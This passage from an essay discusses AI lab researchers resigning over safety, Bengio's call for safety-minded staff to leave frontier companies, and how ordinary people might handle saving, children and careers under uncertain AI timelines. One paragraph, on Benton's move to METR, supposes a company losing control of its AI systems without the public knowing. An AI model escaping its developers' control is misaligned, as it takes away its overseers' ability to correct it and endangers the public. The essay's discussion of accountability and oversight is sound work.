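Staff at the leading laboratories can influence all three choices, and this autumn several argued publicly about how to use that influence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said his colleagues could see the dangers but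 carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Coxon gave up his shares to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Like the money that Camping's followers turned down, this is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make him right. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported two days later that 100 million people had seen his posts.

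Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. Coxon and the people who stayed agreed about much of the danger and disagreed mainly about what one person or one company can do about it.

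David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October, after three and a half years in which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI learns by trial and error, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as systems become more capable. Trial and error works well for most products, but poorly when a mistake can't be reversed. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company was also pausing training at the time, so an AI developer can evidently stop for a while even when it has competitors.

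A few days later, in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He accepted that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than anyone outside, but he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He quoted Altman telling the UN Security Council "We have a choice in front of us", and replied that the heads of the laboratories do not act as if they believe it. He also quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among the staff, who accept the race as a fact and try to make their own part of it safe.

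The usual argument for staying is that a less careful person would take the job. It has some merit, but if a laboratory can replace a researcher so easily that leaving won't slow it down, most of what the researcher contributes by staying would happen without them too. The argument is strongest for someone with unusual convictions in a job that affects safety. A replacement who worried less might never have admitted in public, as Hubinger did, that the company had no plan. The argument is weakest for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable whatever his convictions were.

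Leaving an AI company helps most when the person has more useful work to go to. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, the evaluation group. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explains that a company could go through an intelligence explosion, or lose control of its systems, without the public knowing. He wants companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their AI is improving, and let independent assessors check their safety standards. He thinks even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, but that companies that agreed to restrain themselves could currently be sued under competition law.

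Bengio has a stake in this, because LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, needs staff. His most persuasive evidence is his own experience. For years he told himself that the risks were remote and that others would fix them, because he loved his work. Someone who stays could guard against the same mistake by writing down in advance what would make them leave, and by asking each year which decisions they had changed.

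### Everyone else

MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic can't use the opportunities that make this an influential time for others. Most people are closer to the farmer's position than to Hubinger's. They can vote and support the demands Benton describes, but doing so takes up very little of their lives.

Some people are spending these years trying to get rich before a "permanent underclass" forms. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes fun of them in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks most possible futures bring either annihilation or plenty for everyone, and that a few oligarchs keep everything in only a small share of them. Even then, he writes, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so the worst case for everyone else is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

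Alexander would rather people spent the time making art, giving to causes, discovering something or having fun. His example is St Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. People still name churches and daughters after her, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. He argues that if humanity fills the galaxy, its historians will study everyone alive today just as closely.

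Alexander is right about the chase, but the joke about moons makes the danger sound too remote. Borretti describes a future without superintelligence in which ordinary AI automates nearly every job and people live on what they already own or on welfare. Someone with no savings has good reason to fear that. But for most people, the generosity of welfare, which is a political question, will matter more than a few years of overtime. Fame among future historians is also a weak reason to be kind. Giving the cloth would have been worthwhile even if everyone had forgotten it by evening, because the man had blood in his eyes.

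Saving is easier to calculate. Suppose a person would normally save 15 per cent of their income, and that at either stage of life each further doubling of their spending is worth as much to them as the one before. Their choice then implies that they give old age a weight of b = 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, where the present has a weight of 1. If they think there is a chance p that the money will be useless, the weight falls to b(1 − p), and the best share to save is

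b(1 − p)/(1 + b(1 − p))

They should still save about 8 per cent if p is 50 per cent, and about 3 per cent if p is 80 per cent. Stopping altogether makes sense only for someone who is certain. If AI might instead take their job and leave their investments intact, they have a reason to save more. In a 2023 post for people worried about AI, Mowshowitz similarly advised them to save most of what they otherwise would for retirement.

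Mowshowitz also thought that people who want children should have them. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, yet parents did not usually conclude that their children's lives, even the short ones, had been pointless. Someone may still reasonably hesitate to bring a child into a danger they take seriously. But waiting ten years to see what happens can decide the matter, because by then many people can no longer have children.

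The useful way to compare careers is by how soon they bring benefits. A nurse can help patients after about three years of training, so becoming one is worthwhile on almost any forecast of when the Singularity will come. Training for fifteen years as a surgeon is riskier, but if everyone refused to do it and the Singularity came late, there would be no new surgeons.

| | **It comes soon** | **It comes late** | **It never comes** |
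|---|---|---|---|
| **Exercising and not smoking** | Better health until then | A better chance of being there | More healthy years |
| **Saving somewhat less than usual** | Some money may go unused | A modest income until then | A modest income in old age |
| **Spending everything now** | A few pleasant years | Decades of hardship | Poverty in old age |
| **Giving up friends to chase a fortune** | The last ordinary years wasted | Loneliness, and perhaps money | Loneliness, and perhaps money |
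| **Keeping up friendships** | Good company until then | Good company, and help in a crisis | Good company, and help in old age |

The choices in the first, second and last rows are reasonable whichever date turns out to be right, but spending everything is a bet on one date. In 1948 the writer C. S. Lewis gave much the same advice to people who asked how they should live under the threat of the atomic bomb. He reminded them that they had all been going to die before anyone invented it, and said that if it was coming, they should be working, teaching, reading, bathing the children and talking to their friends when it came.
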